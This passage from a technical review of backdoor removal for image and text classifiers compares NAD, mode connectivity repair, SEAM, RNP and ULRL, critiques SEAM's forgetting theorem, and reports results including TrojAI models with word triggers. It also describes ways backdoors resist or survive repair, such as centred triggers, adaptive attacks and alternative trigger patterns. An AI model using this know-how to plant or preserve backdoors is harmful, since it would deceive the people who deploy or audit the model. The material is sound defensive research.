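Li and colleagues also compared NAD with retraining on triggered images that carried their correct labels. For the BadNets patch, retraining with the real trigger left an ASR of 3.91%, slightly better than NAD. For the clean-label attack, it left 25.23%, compared with NAD's 9.18%, even though it used the real trigger, which a defender would not normally have. Retraining with a reconstructed trigger did worse still, at 31.23%.

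An attacker who knows about NAD might put the trigger in the middle of the image, where the network's activations are already strong, so that the trigger changes the attention map less. Li and colleagues tried this with a square at four levels of contrast. Against the strongest version, fine-tuning left an ASR of 90.77%, while NAD left 5.83%. NAD also lowered the ASR of an attack that shifts every class to the next one, from 79% to 9.7%. Neither attack was trained directly against NAD's loss, so these tests provide little evidence of how NAD would perform against an attacker who could do that.

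### Mode connectivity repair and the other baselines

MCR comes from research on how trained networks relate to one another. Two networks of the same design, trained separately, usually have very different weights, but a curve of equally accurate networks often connects them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used such a curve for repair:

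φ(t) = (1−t)²w₁ + 2t(1−t)θ + t²w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of two backdoored models, θ is a third set of weights that bends the curve, and t runs from 0 to 1. The defender repeatedly picks a random t, measures the loss of the model φ(t) on clean images, and adjusts θ to reduce it, keeping w₁ and w₂ fixed. The defender then uses a model from along the curve. At t = 0.1, its weights are 81% w₁, 18% θ and 1% w₂.

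With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the mode connectivity repair (MCR) model at t = 0.1 had 88% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 1.1%, compared with 84% and 1.5% for fine-tuning. With 50 images, clean accuracy was 63% after MCR and 46% after fine-tuning, and both attack success rates were below 3%. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, both methods reached 89% clean accuracy with 250 images, but the attack success rate was 4.3% after MCR and 63% after fine-tuning.

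Zhao and colleagues also added random noise to the weights. On CIFAR-10, ACC fell to between 21% and 24%, but ASR stayed above 90%. Large changes to the weights are therefore not enough to remove a backdoor, and the clean data has to guide them. This also limits how much the simpler explanation of NAD can account for.

All of these backdoors used a patch as the trigger, the easiest kind to remove. Zhao and colleagues also worked mainly with two separately trained backdoored models, while someone who downloads a model usually has only one. They suggest that a defender with one model use a fine-tuned copy as the other endpoint. Li and colleagues tried this, but MCR did better against all six attacks when they used the same backdoored model at both ends, and their main table reports that version. MCR also took 100 training passes, compared with ten for NAD. The comparison is fair for a defender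 with one model, but it doesn't show how well MCR would do against these attacks with two.

The fine-pruning results are harder to accept. Fine-pruning includes fine-tuning, yet it left the BadNets backdoor almost intact, while fine-tuning alone reduced the backdoor's ASR to 17.18%. Li and colleagues blame the small number of neurons in the last convolutional layer of WRN-16-1. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested fine-pruning on the same network, also with 5% clean data, and got an ASR of 5.63% for BadNets and 6.99% for the Blended attack. The size of the layer therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues set the amount of pruning so that accuracy matched NAD's, which may have made fine-pruning less effective.

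### Results with more and less clean data

NAD needs a reasonable amount of clean data to work well. Li and colleagues brought the average attack success rate close to zero with 20% of the training set, but with 1% (500 CIFAR-10 images) it was 35.93%, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by 4.69 percentage points.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, repeated the comparison on the same network with the same six types of attack, all on CIFAR-10. They were testing their own extension of NAD, called ARGD. Before repair, the models had an average ASR of 87.53% and ACC of 81.66%. Each cell gives ASR and then ACC after repair:

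| Clean set | Fine-tuning | NAD | MCR | ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.78% / 76.04% | 6.38% / 64.06% | 41.34% / 79.88% | 3.58% / 76.57% |
| 5% | 6.29% / 79.31% | 5.70% / 79.04% | 17.49% / 79.10% | 2.41% / 80.38% |
| 10% | 6.66% / 80.75% | 5.18% / 80.69% | 14.21% / 80.29% | 3.01% / 81.21% |
| 20% | 4.38% / 82.17% | 3.91% / 82.31% | 7.01% / 82.06% | 2.64% / 82.52% |

NAD also did badly with 1% clean data in Xia and colleagues' experiments, where it removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by more than 17 points. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it had kept most of the accuracy but left much of the backdoor in place.

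The fine-tuning column matters more for judging NAD. Nearly all of NAD's advantage over fine-tuning disappeared in Xia and colleagues' tests. With 5% clean data, they measured an ASR of 6.29% after fine-tuning and 5.70% after NAD, while Li and colleagues had measured 37.36% and 7.22%. One reason may be that Xia and colleagues gave the fine-tuning baseline ten more passes than the teacher had. Another may be that they poisoned 20% of the training data for five of the six attacks, and fine-tuning removes backdoors more easily from heavily poisoned models.

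Wu and colleagues found that as the poisoning rate rises from 0.1% to 10%, the ASR left after NAD first increases and then drops sharply, as it does with fine-tuning and fine-pruning. They examined fine-tuning against a clean-label attack to see why. Before fine-tuning, the backdoored model classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly with 5% poisoning but only 92% with 10%, which left more error for fine-tuning to correct. NAD's extra loss is meant to help when the labels provide almost no error, so a test with 20% poisoning can show little of this benefit.

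### Choosing β without knowing the attack

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack. NAD is supposed to repair a network without knowledge of the attack, so a defender using it could not choose β this way. In the centre-trigger tests, for example, β was 20,000 for the strongest square and 10,000 for the three fainter ones, but a defender would not know which square the attacker had used, or even that there was one.

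They also propose that a defender increase β until ACC falls below an acceptable limit. In their tests, a larger β always removed more of the backdoor, so this rule gives the strongest repair that the limit on ACC allows. At β = 50,000, ACC fell by more than half. The rule needs only clean images, though some of them have to be held back to measure accuracy.

The rule makes NAD usable, but a defender who follows it can't count on the average of 7.22%, because that figure comes from β values chosen for each attack. The defender would also give up the full permitted accuracy on every model, including those with an easily removed backdoor or none at all. There may also be no β value that removes the backdoor within the limit. When Wu and colleagues varied β against the Blended attack with 5% poisoning, large values severely reduced accuracy, while small ones left the backdoor in place.

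In two other tests against the Blended attack, NAD either kept ACC high or brought ASR low, but not both. On VGG19, a larger network, Zhu, Wei and colleagues lost only 3.5 points of ACC, but ASR was still 69.22%, compared with 56.21% after fine-tuning. On WRN-16-1, Zhu, Wang and colleagues reduced ASR to 5.48%, but ACC fell from 90.30% to 75.97%. The networks differ, so β probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but neither test came close to the combination of 4.04% ASR and a 3.3-point ACC loss that Li and colleagues report for Blend. Li and colleagues' conclusion that NAD needs no exhaustive tuning looks too optimistic.

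### Comparing layers as well as maps

NAD compares each of the student's maps with the teacher's map from the same depth. Attention relation graph distillation (ARGD), the extension by Xia and colleagues, also compares how the maps at different depths relate to one another. For each image it builds a small graph for each network, with an attention map at every node. The edge between two nodes is the distance between their maps, after resizing them to the same dimensions:

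Eᵢⱼ = ‖ resized Aᵢ − resized Aⱼ ‖

With three maps there are three edges. The student has to match the teacher's edges as well as its maps. A third term compares every map in the student with every map in the teacher, and gives more weight to pairs that a small trained component scores as closely related. The full loss is

L = CE + L_node + L_edge + L_embedding

where L_node is essentially NAD's distance. Xia and colleagues added the terms one at a time, with 5% clean data:

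| Terms in the loss | ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only (fine-tuning) | 6.29% | 79.31% |
| + matching maps (NAD) | 5.70% | 79.04% |
| + matching edges | 3.03% | 79.88% |
| + comparison across layers | 2.41% | 80.38% |

Most of ARGD's improvement over NAD came from the graph's edges. The results are averages over six attacks that fine-tuning had already nearly removed, so they do not show how well ARGD would work against a backdoor that resists fine-tuning. ARGD's clearest advantage is at 1% clean data, where it kept 12.5 points more accuracy than NAD. ARGD's loss also has no β to set for each attack.

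Other researchers have adapted teacher-guided repair to different kinds of model. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) applies it to graph neural networks, which work on data such as social networks, and uses maps that show which nodes the model responds to most. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) repairs a model that sorts images into groups without labels. It uses a teacher trained without any poison, which is a stronger assumption than NAD's. After 50 passes, accuracy on triggered images had risen only from 73.3% to 85.8%.

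### NAD in recent comparisons

Newer papers mostly use NAD as a baseline to beat, so their authors have little reason to tune it well. In tests by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, NAD reduced the average ASR of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 93.21% to 14.15%, while fine-pruning reduced it to 20.81%. NAD's 14.15% is about twice the average ASR that Li and colleagues reported, though the two groups tested different attacks.

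NAD can lower a model's accuracy even when there is no backdoor to remove. In tests by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, it reduced the accuracy of an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model from 91.19% to 87.34%. Xu and colleagues, using a different code base, also measured a loss on the clean twins of two backdoored models. When the twins were fully trained, NAD lowered their accuracy by 0.81 and 1.15 points, while fine-tuning barely lowered it. Undertrained twins, which had stopped at about 83% accuracy, gained six to seven points from either method.

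It is uncertain how well NAD transfers to newer systems. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) applies it to the image-processing part of a model that answers questions about pictures. ASR fell only from 92.00% to 89.33%, and the score on ordinary questions fell from 60.45 to 57.17. The language part went unrepaired because NAD's maps come from the channels of a convolutional network and have no direct equivalent there. NAD did better in *BackWeak* (2025), which studies attackers who publish a backdoored teacher for others to distil. Applying NAD to the teacher before distillation removed the backdoor, which relied on very subtle shifts in the teacher's outputs.

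A low ASR after NAD may also overstate the repair, because it measures only the original trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for other patterns that activate the same backdoor. They averaged the difference between a model's features with and without the trigger to get a direction in feature space, then searched for small changes to each image that moved its features in this direction and produced the target label. These new patterns still worked on most images after repairs, including NAD, that had made the original trigger almost useless.

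Small, carefully computed changes to an input can also fool networks that never had a backdoor, so a new pattern's success does not prove the old backdoor survived. Abad and colleagues use the direction in which the features move to separate the two cases, but they also found that ordinary attacks aimed at the target label often move the features the same way. The fairest comparison would be the success rate of the same search on a model that was never poisoned.

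## SEAM and forgetting by wrong labels

Fine-tuning and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) aim to keep the model accurate throughout the repair. In SEAM, the method of Zhu, Tang and colleagues, the defender first trains the model on wrong labels to destroy its accuracy, then retrains it on the real task. The retraining images carry no triggers, so they should not restore the backdoor.

### The algorithm

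The defender needs a forgetting set and a recovery set, both clean, with no images in common. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, they held 50 and 5,000 images. The repair has five steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on clean inputs.
2. Give every image in the forgetting set a label chosen at random from the wrong classes.
3. Train the model on these labels for one epoch (one pass over the set).
4. Measure accuracy again. If it is not yet below min(2/C, 0.6), where C is the number of classes, go back to step 2 and draw new labels.
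5. Train the model on the recovery set, with correct labels, until its accuracy reaches 97% of the figure from step 1.

Forgetting typically took fewer than ten epochs and recovery at most 100.

Random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/C, so the limit of 2/C is twice that. It is 20% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 4.7% for 43 kinds of traffic sign. With two classes, 2/C would be 100%, and a single mistake would put a model below it. The cap of 0.6 prevents this by requiring a two-class model to fall below 60%, a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The cap also applies to three classes, where 2/C is 66.7%. In the recovery stage, a model that started at 93% accuracy has to get back to 90.2%.

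Drawing new labels every epoch makes it harder for the model to memorise 50 particular wrong answers. Over many epochs, a picture of a dog gets each of the nine other labels about equally often. The average loss is then lowest when the model assigns a probability of 1/9 to each wrong class and zero to "dog", so training favours no single wrong class.

With two classes, the only wrong label is the opposite one, so the wrong labels aren't random and stay the same in every epoch. The model can fit them perfectly by reversing its old answers. Suppose its last layer computes a score that is positive for class A and negative for class B. Flipping the sign of every weight in that layer would fit all the wrong labels and leave every earlier feature intact, including those that respond to the trigger. Recovery could then flip the signs back and restore the backdoor. Training might not take this route,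 and it stops just below 60% accuracy, well before a full reversal. SEAM did weaken backdoors in two-class sentiment classifiers for reviews, so the problem may be mostly theoretical.

### A linear model of forgetting

Zhu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using wrong labels. They treat the model as having learned two tasks together, its real task and the backdoor task of recognising the trigger. SEAM's two stages are further tasks, learned one after the other. The argument concerns how much each new task changes the model's answers on the earlier ones.

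They calculate this with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which replaces the network with a linear approximation around its current weights:

f_new(x) ≈ f_old(x) + ⟨φ(x), w_new − w_old⟩

Here w_old and w_new are the weights before and after the new training, and f_old and f_new are the corresponding models. φ(x) lists how sensitive the output on input x is to a small change in each weight. The estimated change in the output is the sum of these sensitivities, each multiplied by the actual change in its weight. The approximation assumes that φ(x) stays the same during training.

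For a set of inputs X, their measure of forgetting is

Δ(X) = Σ (f_new(x) − f_old(x))²

In a linear model, an exact formula gives the change in the weights. Let Φ_F be the table of sensitivities φ(x) for all images in the forgetting set, with one row per image, and Φ_X the same table for the inputs X. Then

w_new − w_old = Φ_Fᵀ (Φ_F Φ_Fᵀ + λI)⁻¹ r

where λ is a constant that keeps the weight changes small and r is the residual, the new labels minus the model's current predictions:

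r = y_new − f_old(X_F)

Putting this into the measure of forgetting gives

Δ(X) = ‖M r‖², with M = Φ_X Φ_Fᵀ (Φ_F Φ_Fᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The matrix M depends on the images but not on their new labels. Each row corresponds to one input in X and contains the influence of every forgetting image on that input. The defender can choose the labels, which enter only through r.

This explains why plain fine-tuning causes so little forgetting. Suppose the model gives the correct class of each of 50 images a probability of 0.99. With correct labels, the residual for that class is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 on each image, and the squares add up to 0.005. With wrong labels, the target for that class is 0, so each residual is −0.99, and the squares add up to about 49.

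Theorem 4 in the paper makes the stronger claim that random wrong labels maximise the residual and therefore maximise forgetting on any input, with or without a trigger. If this were true, no other labelling of the same images could disrupt an unknown backdoor more.

### Problems with Theorem 4

The first half of the theorem holds for a well-trained model. The label for each class can only be 0 or 1, so if the model's prediction for the correct class is close to 1, changing that label to 0 makes the difference between label and prediction as large as possible.

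The second half does not follow, because forgetting depends on M r, not on r alone. Suppose there is one test input and two forgetting images, with M = (0.5, −0.5). Because the second entry is negative, lowering the score on the second image raises the score on the test input. If both images get wrong labels, r = (−1, −1), the two effects cancel and the score on the test input does not change. If only the first gets a wrong label, r = (−1, 0) and Δ = 0.25, so the smaller residual causes more forgetting.

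The proof in the paper's appendix establishes less than the theorem in its main text. It places forgetting between two bounds,

a‖r‖² ≤ Δ(X) ≤ b‖r‖²

where a and b depend on the images, and shows that wrong labels maximise both bounds. The actual amount can still lie anywhere between them. If a = 0.01 and b = 4, a residual with ‖r‖² = 50 allows any Δ from 0.5 to 200, while one with ‖r‖² = 25 allows any Δ from 0.25 to 100. The smaller residual could easily come out ahead.

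Even the lower bound relies on the doubtful assumption that the matrix Φ_X Φ_Fᵀ is symmetric and invertible. This matrix compares one set of images with another, so it is generally not symmetric, and it is square only if the two sets are the same size. For a single triggered image and 50 forgetting images, it has one row and 50 columns. Many different residuals then produce no change, and the only guaranteed lower bound is zero.

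The proof also simplifies the case of more than two classes by considering only the output for each image's own class. A ten-class model has ten outputs, each with its own residuals. Suppose the attacker's target is "bird". To break the backdoor, training has to lower the bird output on triggered images. In a balanced forgetting set of 50 images, the five birds get other labels, which gives the bird output five residuals of −1. About one in nine of the other 45 images gets the label "bird", which gives it about five residuals of +1, so on average the residuals add up to zero. The proof leaves out these positive residuals, which push the bird output up.

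Whether a triggered image's bird score falls therefore depends on which forgetting images influence that score most. If the triggered image's features are close to those of real birds, its score should fall with theirs. The Feature Shift Tuning paper found this kind of overlap when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data, so SEAM may work for a reason that the theorem does not cover.

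The theorem also doesn't justify choosing the wrong labels at random. Labelling every dog "cat" would produce the same residual, by the paper's definition, as giving each dog a different wrong label. The linear approximation is most accurate when the weights change little, but the forgetting stage is meant to change the model drastically. The formula also describes a model trained until it fits the new labels, while SEAM stops as soon as accuracy is low enough. The theory explains well why correct labels leave a backdoor in place, but it does not show that random wrong labels are the best way to remove one.

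### Why recovery should not restore the backdoor

Theorem 5 uses the same approximation for the second stage, now starting from the model that has learned the wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues assume that this model gives random wrong answers to everything, so the residual should be about equally large for the real task and the backdoor. What differs is the similarity between the inputs X and the recovery images C, which they measure by

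‖V_Xᵀ V_C‖²

The columns of V_X are the main directions in which the sensitivities φ(x) vary across the inputs X, and the columns of V_C are the corresponding directions for the recovery set. The product is large when the two sets of directions mostly overlap and zero when they are at right angles.

Clean test images resemble the recovery images, so retraining changes the model's answers on them a great deal, and the model relearns the real task. Zhu and colleagues argue that triggered images resemble the recovery images much less, so retraining should hardly change the model's answers on them and the backdoor should stay forgotten.

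SEAM depends on triggered images being unlike clean ones. An attacker can try to prevent this, and SEAM works less well against an attack designed to make the features of the two overlap. The model's answer to a triggered image can also change without the backdoor returning. For example, its answer to a triggered picture of a dog can change from a random label to "dog", which is what the defender wants.

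The test results suggest that this happens. If the answers on triggered images stayed random after recovery, the attack success rate (ASR), the share that match the attacker's target, would be about 10% on CIFAR-10. In the main tests, SEAM left an ASR between 1% and 4%, so recovery probably corrected many of these answers, which is better than the theorem predicts.

### Changing the number of wrong labels

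To test the theory, Zhu and colleagues trained a VGG-16 image network on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 2,500 of which carried a polygon trigger. The model reached 92% clean accuracy (ACC) and a 99% attack success rate (ASR). They then ran the forgetting stage ten times, each for one epoch on 1,000 clean images. In the first run, 100 of the images had wrong labels, in the second 200, and so on up to all 1,000.

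ACC and ASR both fell as the number of wrong labels rose, and both were almost zero when all the labels were wrong. ASR fell slightly faster. Each run used batches of 256 images, so it updated the weights only four times.

This experiment is good evidence that wrong labels on clean images can disrupt a backdoor the defender has never seen, but weaker evidence for Theorem 4. More wrong labels caused more forgetting on average, but the experiment did not compare random wrong labels with other ways of choosing them. It also covered only one model and one trigger.

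The very low accuracy also shows that "forgetting" is not quite the right word. A model guessing at random among ten classes would still be right about 10% of the time. To score almost zero, a model has to avoid the correct class consistently, so it must still detect that class. Most of what the model had learned was probably still there, but mapped to different labels.

### Which layers change

Zhu and colleagues' comparison of VGG-16's layers before the repair, after forgetting and after recovery supports this. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether pairs of images that produce similar activations in one version of a layer also do so in another. It ranges from 0, when the versions have nothing in common, to 1, when they match.

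The layers nearest the input changed little during forgetting, and the changes grew larger towards the output. The early layers of an image network usually detect simple patterns such as edges, while later ones combine them into objects and classes. Recovery therefore has to rebuild mainly the last layers, which helps explain why a small clean set is enough and why the whole repair takes less than 7% of the original training time.

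A similar pattern appeared in a ResNet-18 model with an "entangled watermark", a backdoor that a model's owner plants to prove ownership. The owner trains the watermark to share features with the real task, so that removing it should also damage performance on that task. Many early-layer features survived here too.

Zhu and colleagues made the VGG-16 comparison on clean images, so it does not directly show what happens to the features that respond to the trigger. If the early layers barely change, those features may survive there too without affecting the output. The paper therefore describes SEAM as disabling a backdoor rather than removing every trace of it. The comparison also makes the assumption that φ(x) stays the same look reasonable for the early layers but wrong for the later ones. Feature Shift Tuning disturbs the end of the network more directly than SEAM does.

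### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

The researchers behind NAD later developed their own way of making a model forget. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, use forgetting to find the backdoor and then cut it out of the original model. Their method, RNP, has three stages, all using the same small clean set:

1. **Unlearn.** Adjust all the weights to increase the loss on the correctly labelled clean images, until accuracy is no better than guessing. This is called gradient ascent, the reverse of ordinary training.
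2. **Recover.** Freeze the damaged weights and multiply the output of each filter by its own number between 0 and 1. (A filter is a group of weights that detects one pattern.) All the numbers start at 1. Train only these numbers, to reduce the loss on the same images.
3. **Prune.** Go back to the original model and remove the filters whose numbers have fallen below a threshold.

Recovery has to be coarser than unlearning. If the defender retrained every weight, the model could return to where it started. Li and colleagues tried all four combinations of adjusting single weights or whole filters in the two stages. Only adjusting single weights during unlearning and whole filters during recovery removed the backdoor effectively.

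Their explanation is that unlearning damages the clean features and leaves the backdoor mostly intact, and that recovery then reuses the backdoor's neurons for the real task. The explanation may be simpler. Recovery can only weaken filters, because the numbers can't rise above 1. After unlearning, the model tends to give clean images the attacker's target label, and weakening the filters that push towards this label is an easy way to reduce the errors.

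In a ResNet-18 with about 4,800 filters and a BadNets patch backdoor, removing 23 filters left ASR at 81%. Removing 41 cut it to 0.2%, with ACC at 92.22%, while removing 178 reduced ACC to 86.92%. A defender can't measure ASR, so has to choose the threshold by ACC, accepting a fall of about two points.

The first stage alone can reveal the target label. In tests on ten attacks, Li and colleagues always identified it from what the unlearned model predicted for clean images. A standard detection method, which reconstructs a possible trigger for each class, found the right label in only 15% of cases when the trigger was faint stripes, and never for one of the other attacks.

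### What RNP implies for SEAM

This finding is hard to reconcile with Theorem 4. Zhu and colleagues claim that destroying a model's accuracy on clean images also makes it forget the backdoor, but Li and colleagues did this to their models and found the backdoor largely intact. The two procedures look much the same by the theorem's measure, since both push the score of the correct class towards zero.

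The difference may come from which wrong answers they produce. Gradient ascent only pushes the model away from the right answer, and in a backdoored model the easiest wrong answer may be the attacker's target. Random wrong labels discourage this, because a model that always answered "bird" would match them only about one time in nine. If so, SEAM could work because its labels are random, even though randomness plays no part in the theorem. Neither group tested this.

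Li and colleagues did replace gradient ascent with training on wrong labels in one experiment. Each cell gives ASR and then ACC after the repair, with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images:

| Attack | Gradient ascent (RNP) | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.20% / 92.22% | 3.64% / 80.58% |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 0.43% / 94.62% | 0.73% / 93.78% |
| Clean-label | 8.87% / 91.92% | 4.00% / 71.12% |
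| Dynamic (trigger varies by image) | 15.24% / 90.18% | 76.06% / 83.33% |
| FC (poison that imitates another class's features) | 1.80% / 90.93% | 17.33% / 80.23% |

Wrong labels did worse in almost every respect. Li and colleagues suggest that training on them disturbs nearly all the neurons, while gradient ascent changes mainly the most influential ones. But they used the labels that the unlearned model had predicted, which would have been mostly the attacker's target, rather than random labels. The experiment therefore trained the model to assign clean images mostly to that target, which SEAM does not do, so the result is little evidence about SEAM.

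The same experiments show that RNP needs both of its first two stages. Without recovery, ASR was below 8% but ACC was at most 40.5%. Without unlearning, ASR stayed above 90%.

### How well RNP works

Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images, RNP reduced the average attack success rate from 96.34% to 5.03% and the average clean accuracy from 93.54% to 92.18%. In the same tests, NAD left an attack success rate of 13.65% and a clean accuracy of 88.10%. Li and colleagues also designed two attacks against RNP, which still had success rates of 13.22% and 18.09% after RNP was applied.

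RNP does much worse when few training images are poisoned. With 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the training data, it left a BadNets model with 84.8% ACC. With 250 poisoned images, it removed the backdoor, but ACC fell to 56.32%, and fine-tuning afterwards raised it only to 77.29%. Li and colleagues think a rare backdoor is more closely mixed with the clean features, so pruning damages both. RNP also lowered ACC by 8 to 12 points on EfficientNet, a network with few spare neurons.

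More clean data, normally the safe choice, can make matters worse too. When the clean set grew to 5,000 images, ACC fell from nearly 90% to below 30% for two attacks whose triggers cover the whole picture. Li and colleagues suspect that the model confuses such triggers with clean features, and that unlearning on more clean images therefore makes RNP more likely to prune clean neurons by accident. The defender would at least notice the fall in ACC.

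### Unlearning only to find suspicious neurons

Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, look for the backdoor only in the last layer, which has one neuron per class, so a CIFAR-10 model has ten to check. Their method, ULRL, also begins with gradient ascent on the clean set, until accuracy falls below 20%. The defender records how much each neuron's weights have changed, marks neurons with unusually large changes as suspicious, and restores the original model.

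The suspicious neurons get new random weights. The defender then fine-tunes the whole network on the clean set with a penalty:

min over θ and w of [ average loss on the clean set + α Σ cos(wᵢ, wᵢ_ori) ]

Here θ is the weights of the earlier layers and w is the weights of the last layer. The sum covers only the suspicious neurons, and cos(wᵢ, wᵢ_ori) is the cosine of the angle between a neuron's new and original weights. It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the penalty keeps the neuron from returning to its old state. Feature Shift Tuning pushes the whole classifier away from its old weights and has to keep correcting the length of the new ones. A cosine penalty doesn't need this correction because the cosine ignores length.

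Min and colleagues work through an example with a Blended backdoor whose target is class 0. Before the repair, ACC was 93.47% and ASR was 99.92%. Unlearning changed neurons 0 and 6 far more than the rest, giving them scores of 23.20 and 12.43 against a threshold of 3.5. Neuron 0 belongs to the target class, but neuron 6 belongs to a class with no special role in the attack, so the search was not very precise. The defender replaced 1,026 parameters (512 weights and one bias for each of the two neurons). ASR was 28.09% after three epochs of relearning and 0.49% after eight, when ACC was 90.43%.

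ULRL looks for the neurons that change most during unlearning, whereas RNP assumes that the backdoor's neurons change least. The two approaches can be compatible because they concern different layers. If gradient ascent drives clean images towards the target label, the earlier layers can keep their response to the trigger while the target label's neuron in the last layer changes a lot.

Min and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images and 10% poisoning. They used 12 attacks on the first network and ten on the second:

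| Method | PreAct-ResNet18: ASR | Change in ACC | VGG19: ASR | Change in ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.18% | – | 95.51% | – |
| Fine-pruning | 25.41% | +0.72 points | 30.40% | +1.62 points |
| RNP | 6.60% | −9.61 points | 10.37% | −6.36 points |
| ULRL | 1.23% | +0.66 points | 12.66% | −1.89 points |

ULRL's small average gain in accuracy on the first network comes from three attacks that had left their models with only 83% to 85% accuracy. On the other nine, accuracy fell by about one point on average. ULRL was less reliable on VGG19, where one attack with a faint, varying trigger still had an ASR of 36.93%. RNP lost far more accuracy here than the 1.4 points reported in its own paper. The networks and attacks differ somewhat between the two tests, but NAD also tended to do worse when other groups tested it.

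Min and colleagues chose the learning rate and α separately for each dataset and network, and α ranged from 0.001 to 1. They report that a few backdoors disappeared only at a higher learning rate, and a defender who can't measure ASR would not know to use it. They did not test ULRL at low poisoning rates, where RNP failed.

With only 50 or 100 clean images, ULRL left much of the backdoor in place for several of the subtler attacks. Min and colleagues think this is too few images to identify the right neurons. SEAM avoids this difficulty because it does not try to locate the backdoor, and 50 images were enough for its forgetting stage on CIFAR-10. Neither the RNP paper nor the ULRL paper includes a comparison with SEAM, so it is unclear which of the three methods works best with very little clean data.

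## How SEAM performed in tests

Zhu and colleagues report most of SEAM's results as a single score, which they call Fidelity:

Fidelity = (ACC after repair − ASR after repair) / ACC before repair

In one test, SEAM repaired a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 and infected with the TrojanNet backdoor. The network's clean accuracy (ACC) fell from 95.11% to 94.25% and its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 3.67%, so its Fidelity was (94.25 − 3.67) / 95.11 = 95.24%. The unrepaired network's Fidelity would be −5.1%.

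A point of lost accuracy lowers Fidelity as much as a point of remaining ASR, so two models can get the same score even when few users would think them equally good. The VGG16 model, for example, would have scored the same 95.24% with no backdoor and an ACC of 90.58%, or with its accuracy intact and an ASR of 4.53%.

Fidelity also doesn't distinguish between correct and incorrect labels for a triggered image, as long as the label isn't the attacker's. A triggered picture of a dog counts the same whether the model classifies it as "dog" or "frog".

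### Three image datasets

The main tests used handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10, with four network designs for each. The forgetting set was 0.1% of the size of the training data, and the recovery set was 10%. Zhu and colleagues gave each network one of two backdoors, Reflection or TrojanNet. For Reflection, they tried 200 pictures as reflections and kept those that fooled a model most often. TrojanNet's trigger was a square of 16 black and white pixels.

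The tests covered 24 backdoored models, all with an ASR of at least 99.68%. After SEAM, ASR was between 0% and 3.67%, and Fidelity was between 95.24% and 99.63%. No model lost more than 2.5 points of ACC. The fall in ASR is more informative than the small loss of ACC, which is partly due to SEAM retraining each model until accuracy is back to 97% of its old value.

SEAM did not always beat the older methods with a clean set of this size. On traffic signs with the Reflection backdoor, fine-pruning had higher Fidelity than SEAM on all four networks, at 99.48% to 100.25% compared with 96.71% to 98.75%. (Fidelity can exceed 100% because a repair sometimes raises accuracy.) On CIFAR-10 with the same attack, SEAM did better, at 96.65% to 98.04% compared with 82.03% to 92.25% for fine-pruning.

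Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the model to ignore it, scored below zero on two of the digit networks. It searches for small patterns, while a reflection used as a trigger can cover the whole image.

SEAM was also faster. Repairing a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 with the Reflection backdoor took 686 seconds, compared with 1,293 for fine-pruning and 1,662 for Neural Cleanse. The comparison somewhat favours SEAM because it stops as soon as accuracy has recovered, whereas Zhu and colleagues set fine-pruning to run 300 passes of fine-tuning.

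The repaired ResNet18 models were nearly as accurate as models trained from scratch on all the data. On CIFAR-10, SEAM reached 91.43% accuracy, within one percentage point of full training, and took about 12 minutes instead of about three hours. On traffic signs, it reached 97.16%, within 0.2 percentage points of full training.

SEAM also lowered accuracy only slightly on models with no backdoor, by between 0.70 and 1.49 points in a separate test on four CIFAR-10 models with only 0.1% clean data. The ResNet18 result is doubtful because the model's starting accuracy was 93.09%, which is the figure in the main results for the ResNet18 infected with Reflection. The uninfected ResNet18 had 96.50%.

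### Thousands of competition models

TrojAI is a backdoor-detection competition founded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In each round the organisers release a large set of models, some clean and some infected, with a few clean examples for each. Zhu and colleagues used the models from Rounds 3 to 7, nearly 10,000 in all, and averaged their results over the infected ones.

Rounds 3 and 4 contain image classifiers. Their triggers are coloured polygons and Instagram-style filters, and some Round 4 triggers work only at a particular position relative to the object. Rounds 5 and 6 contain classifiers that sort film and product reviews into positive and negative. A trigger in these rounds can be a character such as "@", a rare word such as "cromulent" or a short phrase. The Round 7 models find names in a text and label them by type.

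The clean set was about 0.1% of the training data, which for the image models meant three to five pictures per class. The table gives average Fidelity and, for SEAM, the average time per model:

| Round | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | SEAM | Time for SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53.42% | 71.33% | 89.84% | 39 s |
| 4 | 54.15% | 72.81% | 88.75% | 39 s |
| 5 | 67.27% | 64.49% | 88.30% | 41 s |
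| 6 | 64.18% | 63.39% | 89.16% | 47 s |
| 7 | 61.90% | 67.13% | 92.65% | 49 s |

Fine-pruning took between 34 and 44 minutes per model, again partly because of its settings, which this time called for 1,000 passes.

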